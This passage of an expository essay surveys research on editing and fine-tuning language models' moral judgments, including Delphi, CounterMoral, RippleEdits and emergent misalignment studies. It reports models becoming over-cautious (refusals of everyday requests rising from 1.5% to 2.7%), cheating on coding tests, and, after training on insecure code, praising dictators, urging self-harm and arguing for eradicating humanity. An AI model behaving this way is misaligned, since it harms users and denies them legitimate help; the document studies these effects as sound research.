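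When two statements have similar gradients, editing one can wrongly change the other. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the statement and its negation had very similar gradients. A moral patch could fail the same way if training that makes "wrong" more likely after "lying to this patient is" also makes it more likely after "lying to this patient is not". Qin and colleagues found the opposite problem between languages. When they edited a fact in a bilingual model in either Chinese or English, the gradients for the two languages had almost nothing in common, and the edit mostly failed to carry over to the other language. A hospital that corrected a similar model in English could not assume that it had also corrected the advice in Chinese.

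Edits also disturb facts that have no logical connection to them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that an edit mainly affects facts whose internal representations are similar to that of the edited fact, even if the facts are unrelated in the world. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested this with five editing methods on three models. The similarity of two facts' internal representations predicted how much an edit to one would disturb the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92. Gradient similarity was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.69. One likely reason is that gradient similarity describes the effects of ordinary training steps, and these editing methods change the weights in other ways.

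Wording is only one of the things that can lead a model to connect two cases. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four recent open models on false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then asked about facts up to five links away that the models had previously got right. Across all four models combined, about 36% of those answers became wrong. The figure was 63.5% when the names in the edited fact and the other fact were nearly identical, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total, and overall, name similarity explained almost nothing about which answers became wrong. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer also appeared in many other facts. The example of the mechanic and the honest doctor is therefore a simplification. Shared wording can make a model treat two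 cases as alike, but so can many other things, most of which overseers cannot detect by reading the cases.

### Delphi and its corrections

Delphi is a model that makes moral judgments, and its makers corrected it in public. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations, many of them taken from an advice column and from internet forums where people ask whether they behaved badly. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model. It could also take context into account. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

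The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and users began posting its mistakes almost immediately. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report that the team then labelled the site more clearly as a research demonstration and released updates to stop racist and sexist judgments. Some verdicts reversed completely. An early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but version 1.0.4 responded with "It's acceptable". People disagree on moral grounds about whether that change is a correction, since 39% of Americans in a 2021 poll wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most cases.

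Jiang and colleagues' largest correction was a retrained model, Delphi+. They took 78,131 questions that the public had typed into the site, most of them about gender, race, religion or another social identity, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers. They then added the roughly 200,000 resulting answers to the training data. This correction covered far more cases than a patch on one verdict, but it also worked by supplying correct answers to particular cases.

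To measure the effect, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by the model as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.30% (about 105 statements), and Delphi+'s was 0.68% (about 55). Errors about social and economic status fell from 6.07% to 2.02%, while errors about disability stayed at 0.39%. Errors about religion rose from 0.22% to 0.44%, but that group had so few statements that the rise may be a single extra mistake.

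Roughly half of the errors therefore remained after a correction aimed at this kind of error. However, some of the errors may not have been prejudice. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the original Delphi's error rate fell to 0.19%, a larger improvement than retraining had achieved on the first wording. Delphi may have interpreted some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world treats poor people. If so, the annotators were correcting misreadings as well as moral mistakes, and it is impossible to tell from the error count how many errors were of each kind.

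Delphi also made mistakes unrelated to identity. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It correctly judged that killing a cute bear is wrong but misjudged killing an ugly one. It condemned torturing a cat in secret but accepted it "if others don't see it". It even accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues attribute errors like this last one to phrases that usually accompany good actions and can pull the verdict on a terrible action towards approval. Teaching Delphi to condemn genocide that creates jobs would not by itself teach it to ignore job creation when judging torture.

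One of their smaller experiments also bears on how to choose examples for a patch. They trained one model on about 7% of the data, using only situations described without qualifying phrases, and another on 1% that included situations with and without them. The second model did better. A few well-chosen examples may therefore teach a model more about complicated lies than many corrected verdicts on simple lies would.

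Fraser and colleagues tested whether Delphi's verdicts amounted to a moral outlook. They adapted three psychological questionnaires, rewording each item several times so that the results would not depend on one phrasing, and added short stories from earlier studies of moral judgment. Delphi's answers formed a recognizable pattern, giving more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, as the answers of young, liberal, educated Americans tend to do. Delphi also rejected every item that endorsed harming one person for the greater good.

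That pattern did not reliably predict Delphi's verdicts on cases. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one worker instead of five, but disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose and of the sacrifice in eight similar stories. It strongly agreed that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but mostly disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition. It also called 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which human raters had rated almost entirely innocent.

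People aren't perfectly consistent either, but an overseer who had read only Delphi's questionnaire answers would have mispredicted its verdict on the trolley problem. Correcting that verdict would not show that Delphi now applied the principle it seemed to endorse.

### Editing moral judgments one at a time

Delphi's makers retrained it on a large batch of answers. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, instead changed single moral judgments and tested how far each change spread to other judgments. They used GPT-4 to write 300 edits for each of four ethical frameworks: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit replaces the word usually used to judge an action with an unusual one, so that cheating on an exam, for example, shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

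They applied the edits to GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, using five methods. Single-layer fine-tuning trains one chosen layer of the network. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. ROME (rank-one model editing) calculates a change to one layer so that a chosen phrase produces the new answer. SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether one applies to a question. IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the edited model produced the new judgment.

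| Method | Original sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

After a ROME edit, the model almost always gave the new judgment on the original sentence. But it usually didn't when the question described cheating as "committing academic dishonesty". Ripa and Davies convincingly attribute this to their having attached each ROME edit to the phrase naming the action, which such a rewording removes. Changing "cheating demonstrates" to "cheating exemplifies" keeps that phrase, and ROME scored 0.79 on rewordings of this kind. An overseer who tested only the original sentence would have given LoRA and ROME the same perfect score.

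LoRA's score of 0.86 shows that a single correction can survive rewording fairly well. The study is weaker evidence about whether anyone can correct a model's morals this way. GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, and Ripa and Davies did the research in 2024. To make the test demanding, they also chose edits that run against common sense, and some of these barely concern right and wrong. One edit replaces biodiversity with tourism as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects.

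More importantly, Ripa and Davies used only paraphrases to test how far an edit carried. After teaching the model that cheating shows creativity, they did not test whether it would now advise a student to cheat, or object when a teacher punished a student for cheating. In the invented example of the hospital's assistant, their tests would correspond to the second row, which rewords the same lie, and none would correspond to the mechanic case. They also looked for side effects on neighbouring judgments and found almost none, but they describe those tests as limited too.

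### Facts that should follow from an edited fact

Research on factual editing has gone further, because the implications of a fact are easier to list. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether changing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the model should give the Syrian pound as his country's currency, even when the question refers to him only as the actor who played Jack in *Titanic*. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the original results, methods that change a model's weights passed fewer than half of these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

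More recent methods still fail on many related questions. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known people and things. They scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on conclusions that follow from the edited relation itself (if Ann is Tom's sibling, Tom is Ann's). On questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new answer, like the one about DiCaprio's currency, they scored between 0.26 and 0.50. All three scored zero on questions that refer to the edited person by a different description. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 0.33 and 0.50 on the first kind of question for two models of a newer design, but these scores come from only nine and eight edits. Even the better scores may overstate how well the methods work, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions just by repeating the edited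 fact.

Related errors can remain partly because of where the edit sits in the network. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) traces some of ROME's failures to a "hopping-too-late" problem. A model answers a two-step question in stages, and it may reach the second stage only after the computation has passed the edited layer. Writing the same edit into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, from roughly 16% to 32%, but about two-thirds of the answers were still wrong.

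If moral corrections behave like factual ones, the assistant might learn not to recommend lying to the patient with pancreatic cancer but still recommend lying to the woman in bed 12, even though its notes show that she is the same person. Nobody appears to have tested this with moral verdicts. Models handle the implications of a new fact better when it is in the prompt, which suggests that they can often draw an implication from a correction they can read, even when they fail to draw it from one that is only in their weights.

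One objection to all such benchmarks is that they test only implications that hold for certain, while most real evidence makes other claims more or less likely. Hase and colleagues therefore invented a world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave it known regularities, for example that where people studied affects their likely jobs. They trained a small language model from scratch on 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about this world. As an ideal reasoner to compare it with, they fitted a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same information. Then they gave both models the same new facts, editing them into the language model.

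The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. But it matched the ideal reasoner only 1% of the time on other facts about the same person where the reasoner had changed its answer. In one test, Hase and colleagues edited the fact of which university Grace Stone Coates had attended. The ideal reasoner concluded that she was now more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the language model did not make that change. The edit had few side effects, as it barely affected the model's answers about other people.

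The model had only 83 million weights and, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, lacked some of the basic logical skills of larger models. A larger model might do better, but size alone is not a reliable fix, because Zhang and colleagues found that damage to distant facts was more persistent in their larger models than in the smallest.

### Nobody has specified which other answers should change

Hase and colleagues could say exactly how their model fell short because they had written the rules of its world. They argue that nobody has specified the right result for real corrections. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they may both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The edit therefore doesn't settle the correct answer to "What is Obama's nationality?", which a test of the edited model would need.

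This problem is severe for moral corrections. As with the three repairs to the theory-driven assistant, the right verdict on the cancer lie doesn't settle other verdicts, such as the one on the widower. To count the errors the patch missed, a tester must first decide what those verdicts should be. Rewordings avoid this difficulty because almost everyone agrees that the same lie in other words deserves the same verdict. That may be one reason researchers test them so often.

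Asking annotators to supply the missing answers helps only where they agree. Hase and colleagues note that people can split into two camps over how strongly one claim supports another, and that neither an average nor a majority vote then represents their views well. If half the annotators would tell the widower about the affair and half would say nothing, a label of "partly wrong to stay silent" matches nobody's view.

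A typical edit also consists of only an input and a desired output, with no source or reason for the correction. A junior doctor whose supervisor says "don't tell her that" can ask why, and will apply the correction differently depending on whether the patient asked for the truth or the hospital fears a lawsuit. Fine-tuning on the verdict alone gives the model no such information.

Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to correct. It learned from text by many authors and may partly be imitating whichever of them suits the conversation. If so, a correction could change what the assistant advises when it writes as a hospital ethicist but not when it writes as a sympathetic friend. Fine-tuning for truthful and consistent answers reduces this problem, but nobody knows by how much. Finally, they question why training a model to produce a corrected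 sentence, which is still training it to predict text, should make it revise its other answers as a rational person would.

Another weakness of most editing tests, including *CounterMoral*, is that they replace right answers with wrong ones, because right answers are easy to find. Earlier research that Hase and colleagues cite found that putting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its real mistakes, so a method that does well on these tests may be worse at correcting mistakes.

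Developers can avoid specifying every answer if they have another model to copy. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a prefix of 50 vectors that goes in front of every input and steers a flawed model towards the answers of a safer one. The prefix learns from many examples and aims to shift behaviour generally instead of fixing one verdict, though they call it a patch. It made Llama 3 markedly less toxic, including on a second set of prompts not used in training. The safer model's answers in effect determine which other answers should change. A hospital could use this method only if it already had an assistant that gave the right advice about lying.

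## When training on a few cases changes behaviour far beyond them

Most of the edits described so far changed too little, but training on a narrow set of examples can also change far too much. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

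Researchers call this emergent misalignment: broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the publisher's Japanese summary, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Nadaf points out that the 20% comes from eight questions the researchers had selected, and that the figure was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

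Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same code, but with the user saying they wanted it for a course on computer security. This model showed little of the broad misalignment, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the effect by itself. The examples suggest a helpful programmer when the flawed code is for a class, but a careless or malicious one when the programmer slips it into a customer's program.

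By the same reasoning, fine-tuning the hospital's assistant on thousands of comforting lies to patients might make it dishonest about money and the law as well. Training it on the same lies might do little harm if they were presented as an actor's lines in a class for medical students.

### The persona account

A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, and it predicts better if it can tell what kind of person is writing. On the persona account, it therefore learns to portray many characters, or personas, each of which shapes what it writes on many topics. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of this idea by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which later training selects an assistant persona and refines it. Fine-tuning on bad code can then act as evidence that the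 speaker is a different character, who behaves badly on other subjects too.

An invented example shows how training on insecure code could have a different effect when the code was requested for teaching. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is portraying a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one. When a customer asks for ordinary code, the malicious programmer writes something insecure half the time and the conscientious one 1% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them the malicious programmer is the likelier author, by 2.5 to 1. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so no number of examples would change the odds. A real model doesn't do this calculation, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples, but training might have a similar effect.

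There is evidence that the models contain personas. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the model along these directions made it misbehave on a wide range of tasks.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training had taken place, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The method had three steps:

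1. The model wrote a response under neutral instructions.
2. It then read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words were identical, any difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) came from who was supposed to be speaking.
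3. Nadaf collected these differences for many responses and found the few directions that accounted for most of them.

Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including code and sports. The resulting subspaces, each with 4 dimensions out of 5,120, overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. About 82% of the shared persona structure lay outside the directions that distinguish writing styles, so style did not explain the overlap.

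If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace, subtracting the part of an activation *h* that lies in the subspace gives:

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

Nadaf applied this subtraction at several layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. It reduced the share of misaligned answers to a broad set of questions from 27.7% to zero, while subtracting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona direction to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice. As the strength of the added direction increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, higher than the 27.7% in the model trained on bad advice, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same strength had no effect.

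This is good evidence that the persona structure can produce broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence that overseers could use the subtraction to keep a patch local, because the treated model didn't learn the bad advice either. Its rate of following the narrow training fell from 90.2% to zero, and a patch is useless if the model doesn't learn it. Nadaf concedes that the subtraction may have removed the capacity to represent any bad character. Subtracting the subspace only after training, while the model was answering questions, removed about 36% of the misalignment.

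Nadaf's results on the teaching material are mixed. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material did. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared, and ordinary harmless chat pushed harder than the insecure code. After full training, the models given insecure code misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, and those given the teaching version in 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o. A smaller model may be worse at distinguishing teaching from sabotage, but one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

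### Other explanations, and an uneven spread

Nadaf contrasts the persona account with one that treats the broad change in behaviour as a by-product of training. On that account, the weights that change as the model learns to give bad advice also happen to affect other behaviour, much as in the similarity formula for patches, without any inference about the speaker.

The two accounts differ on whether variety matters. If bad examples are evidence about character, then bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount of bad advice on one. Nadaf found some support for this. The probabilities the model assigned to misaligned answers rose more after joint training on four subjects than after adding together the weight changes from four separate trainings. But when the model gave answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on the mixture and 15.4% on average after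 training on single subjects, a difference that could easily be chance. A mixture of good advice on four subjects produced 1.0%, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

Another possible explanation is forgetting. A model gets its safety training after it has learned to predict text, and further fine-tuning may partly overwrite that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared badly fine-tuned models with the original pre-trained models, question by question. Their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30, so the fine-tuned models tended to do worse on questions where the pre-trained models had already done badly. The researchers also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused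 some. A good chemistry answer doesn't obviously suggest a bad character, so forgetting explains that result better than personas do. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because models that had forgotten the same safety training should all fail on the same questions, and models trained on different subjects did not.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. The changes were more similar when the model already represented the two kinds of question similarly. The topic and wording of a patch may therefore influence where it spreads, even if much of the effect comes through personas.

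These accounts are compatible. Fine-tuning might weaken the assistant persona by overwriting what the model had learned about it, while also strengthening a worse one. Domingues and colleagues add that nobody can yet rank the explanations, because the experiments behind them used different models, data and training.

They built a benchmark, EMERGE, to make such experiments comparable. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humanity, and exclude the topic of the training data. They applied it to eight models and thirteen training sets. For twelve of the sets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models became hardly any worse. Some of the models trained on bad answers had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehaved in quite different ways.

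Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed something similar. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things directly. This fits a persona account that includes more than one bad persona, each with different vices. But an account that allows for any number of personas is little use as an explanation unless we can also use it to predict which one a given set of examples will bring out. For the hospital, this means that an assistant could pass a general test of misalignment and still have become much more willing to deceive.

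### Good examples can spread too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations in twelve areas of life that called for these traits. For example, planning for what could go wrong meant managing withdrawal from a drug safely in a medical conversation and, in an engineering one, installing a risky update in stages.

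They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that score highly. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and answers in them scored higher when they showed the beneficial traits. The other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture. They also trained a comparison model on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing.

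The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had designed for other purposes, and it averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In a further test, where the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health and significantly worse on one. Among the improvements, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating. Conversations about health don't cover how to behave when a coding task can't be passed honestly, so the model had presumably learned something more general.

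A control experiment makes the result more convincing. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. As with the insecure code, the effect depended on which conduct the training presented as right rather than on the subject of the examples.

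The training that improved the model's behaviour also raised the share of requests it refused, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, where it usually isn't. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. But if most of the extra everyday refusals are mistakes, the training turned a correct verdict into a wrong one for roughly one everyday request in a hundred.

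Good behaviour may not be a single trait that training strengthens or weakens. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. A model that did well on one was only slightly more likely to do well on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. A single common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

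Good training may also make later bad training less harmful. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice, its medical answers got worse, but its behaviour on other subjects deteriorated much less than that of a model trained without reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. If the resistance is real, a mistaken trait could become entrenched in the same way and be harder to correct. The researchers warn against locking in personas that turn out to be undesirable.

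Five percent of a large training run is much more than a small correction, and the researchers chose every conversation to express a general trait. Their results show that examples can teach a principle that applies well beyond their own subject, but not that correcting a single verdict would do so.

### Four reasons for the same refusal

A training example can also include the reason for a verdict. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether including the reason makes a difference. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It complied with 92.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

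The researchers wrote four constitutions. Under the consequentialist one, the assistant should judge actions by their results. The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever the results, and the virtue constitution is based on honesty, justice and practical wisdom. Under the fourth, which they called subordinate, the assistant should serve humanity and leave ultimate goals to humans. A larger model then rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests so they followed one of the constitutions.

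All four constitutions usually led to the same verdict. Each version of the assistant refused to explain how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The consequentialist answer cited the pain this would cause and the damage to trust within the team, while the deontological answer cited a dignity that everyone has and nobody may violate, whether or not the results are good.

The researchers trained each model on 500 such answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered many categories in the broad version, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of all HarmBench requests that each model still complied with. The last column gives the percentage for misinformation alone, which the researchers kept out of the training on illegal acts.

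| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Misinformation, after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 28.9 |

Every narrowly trained model became much safer in categories it had not trained on. Before training, the model complied with 90.7% of requests for misinformation. But models trained on harassment still complied with 32% to 44% of requests about chemical and biological dangers, depending on the constitution.

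The ranking of the constitutions also changed with the training data. The virtue model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was the safest after training on harassment alone. After training on illegal acts, the consequentialist model did worse on misinformation than the virtue and deontological models, although all three were about equally safe on misinformation after broad training. Overseers who compared these constitutions only on cases like those in the training data could therefore choose one that does worse on unfamiliar cases.

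HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To find out whether the models had learned more than refusal, Del Pinal and colleagues tested them on 360 statements of moral belief, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible." The original model took the utilitarian side on 61% of the items about utilitarianism and the deontological side on 63% of those about deontology. After training on harassment alone, the figures were 84% and 32% for the consequentialist model and 35% and 96% for the deontological model, although both had learned to refuse the same requests.

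The other two constitutions gave less clear results. The original model already agreed with 93% of the items on virtue, which left little room for an increase. The narrow subordinate models became somewhat more deferential, but the broad one hedged so often that it endorsed deference on only 33% of the items, down from 57%. It explicitly rejected deference on just 5%.

The training answers state their theories openly, so the models may have learned to talk like a utilitarian or a Kantian without learning to act like one. Delphi's questionnaire answers did not predict its verdict on the trolley problem. Even so, the experiment suggests that including a reason with a corrected verdict could show a model which premise to repair. In the hospital case, the reason could be that the patient would soon discover the lie and suffer more, which calls for repairing Fact, or that a doctor must not deceive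 her patients, which calls for repairing Aim. Both reasons lead to the same verdict about the cancer but to different verdicts about the dying woman whose son was killed in the crash, and a model might learn that difference from the reason it is given.

### When a single edit shifts moral judgment

All these experiments used hundreds of examples or more. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested single edits in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios drawn from ten collections, some with clear answers and some much more ambiguous. In one clear case, a student discussing a group project can either credit her teammates or exaggerate her own contribution. Huang and colleagues edited models towards the better or the worse choice in a single scenario, then measured how often the models gave the right answer in others.

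They found that a single edit could raise or lower moral accuracy across many scenarios. Methods that change the weights, including ROME, had larger effects than an instruction in the prompt. The edits hardly affected Llama 3's general knowledge or reasoning. For example, its accuracy on a test of whether one statement follows from another stayed within a percentage point of 85%. A hospital that checked only its assistant's medical knowledge after an edit could therefore miss a broad change in the assistant's moral judgments.

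This seems to contradict *CounterMoral*, which found almost no side effects from editing moral judgments, but at least three differences between the studies could explain the results. First, *CounterMoral* checked a limited set of neighbouring judgments, while BehaviorBench covers everyday manners, fairness and life-and-death dilemmas. Second, the *CounterMoral* edit saying that cheating shows "creativity" is odd but doesn't clearly describe a bad person, whereas the student in Huang and colleagues' edit who takes credit for her teammates' work is plainly behaving badly. Third, Huang and colleagues edited models trained to act as assistants, while *CounterMoral* edited GPT2-XL, which had learned only to predict text and so may have had no settled character for an edit to change.

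Nobody has run the same edits and tests on both kinds of model to separate these explanations. An edit might also lower accuracy by making a model answer moral questions carelessly, without giving it worse values. Carelessness doesn't as easily explain improvements after edits towards good behaviour.

### What an example suggests about the agent

Askell and colleagues fear that if Claude were trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did the person no good, it would learn to protect itself from blame. The persona account helps explain this fear. They think training in a narrow behaviour often changes the model's understanding of who it is, which is one of their two main reasons for preferring good judgment to strict rules. The other is that Claude is capable enough to use judgment, as an experienced professional would.

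In this example, the harm comes from training on the unusual cases. When somebody is in serious distress, a caring adviser and a self-protective one would both suggest a therapist, so the suggestion reveals little about which of them is speaking. But suppose a man says he misses his late dog and would like to talk about her for a few minutes. The caring adviser would ask what the dog was like, while the self-protective one would give him the number of a counselling service. Training that rewards the second response rewards something mainly a self-protective adviser would do. The AI could then become self-protective in conversations unrelated to feelings, such as when a user wants a frank opinion on whether a mole looks dangerous.

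The experiments support the general mechanism better than this particular prediction. The closest result is from OpenAI's beneficial-trait model, which refused 40% of requests in an evaluation of unhealthy emotional reliance, up from 7%. It scored perfectly on that evaluation, so the refusals may well have been right. But an evaluation that rewards caution doesn't measure whether the model has also become too cautious with the man who misses his dog.

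Explaining a rule can change what a model learns from it. If the training examples include the explanation that Claude recommends a therapist because it can't see the person or check on them tomorrow, the same advice becomes something a caring adviser would give. Askell and colleagues therefore try to explain the rules they keep. An explanation would not help much with a rule that is bad for people in some cases, since there may be no caring reason to follow it there.

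The hospital could correct the verdict on the cancer lie with any of these three answers:

- The assistant declines to discuss the matter and refers the doctor to the legal department.
- It says that hospital policy prohibits false statements to patients.
- It says that the patient has decisions to make about the time she has left, and helps the doctor find gentle words for her and for her son.

Each of the three answers stops the assistant from approving the lie, but the first suggests an adviser who avoids blame, the second an adviser who obeys the hospital, and the third an adviser who is honest and kind. If the persona account is right, the first could make the assistant evasive about drug doses, and the second might leave it willing to lie wherever no policy forbids it. The third is the most likely to also correct the verdict on the mechanic's lie about the brakes, and the least likely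 to make the assistant tell patients their survival odds when they don't want to know them.

A correction is least likely to change an AI's behaviour elsewhere when good and bad advisers would both follow it in the same way. For example, if a hospital moves its pathology department and trains its AI assistant to send biopsies to the new address, the new behaviour is not evidence of the assistant's character. Few corrections of moral verdicts are like this, because how an agent treats a frightened patient, for instance, is usually good evidence of its character.

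## Teaching a language model principles instead of answers

A model trained on corrected verdicts has to infer the principle behind them and may infer the wrong one. Developers can instead write the principle down and base the training on that text. Suppose the hospital chooses "never deceive patients about a decision that is theirs to make", because a woman with pancreatic cancer may want to spend her last months differently if she knows how few she has left. The hospital still has to train its assistant to follow this principle.

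### From a written principle to a trained model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model correct its own answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When the researchers ask what is harmful about this answer, the model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the hacking.

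Bai and colleagues had a language model revise its answers to about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model revised each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers used those choices to determine which answers to reward in reinforcement learning.

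With this method, the hospital's assistant would approve the lie to the cancer patient, criticise its approval against the principle, and then rewrite its advice. Only the rewritten advice would go into the training data. The principle would therefore affect which answers the assistant learned to give, but the assistant would never train on the principle itself.

The principle can be very short. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the Constitutional AI team replaced a detailed constitution with roughly the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model behaved quite well and detected harm better than a model trained on human ratings. But a model has to work out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and overseers may not notice a biased interpretation until people are using the model. If the hospital wrote only "be honest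 with patients", the assistant might apply the idea of honesty it had learned from clinics where doctors soften every diagnosis.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text as well as the answers:

1. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt and has a model reason in writing before it answers, so that the reasoning refers to the policy.
2. It deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer. The model must now learn to recall the policy unaided.
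3. It uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well with a grader that can read the policy.

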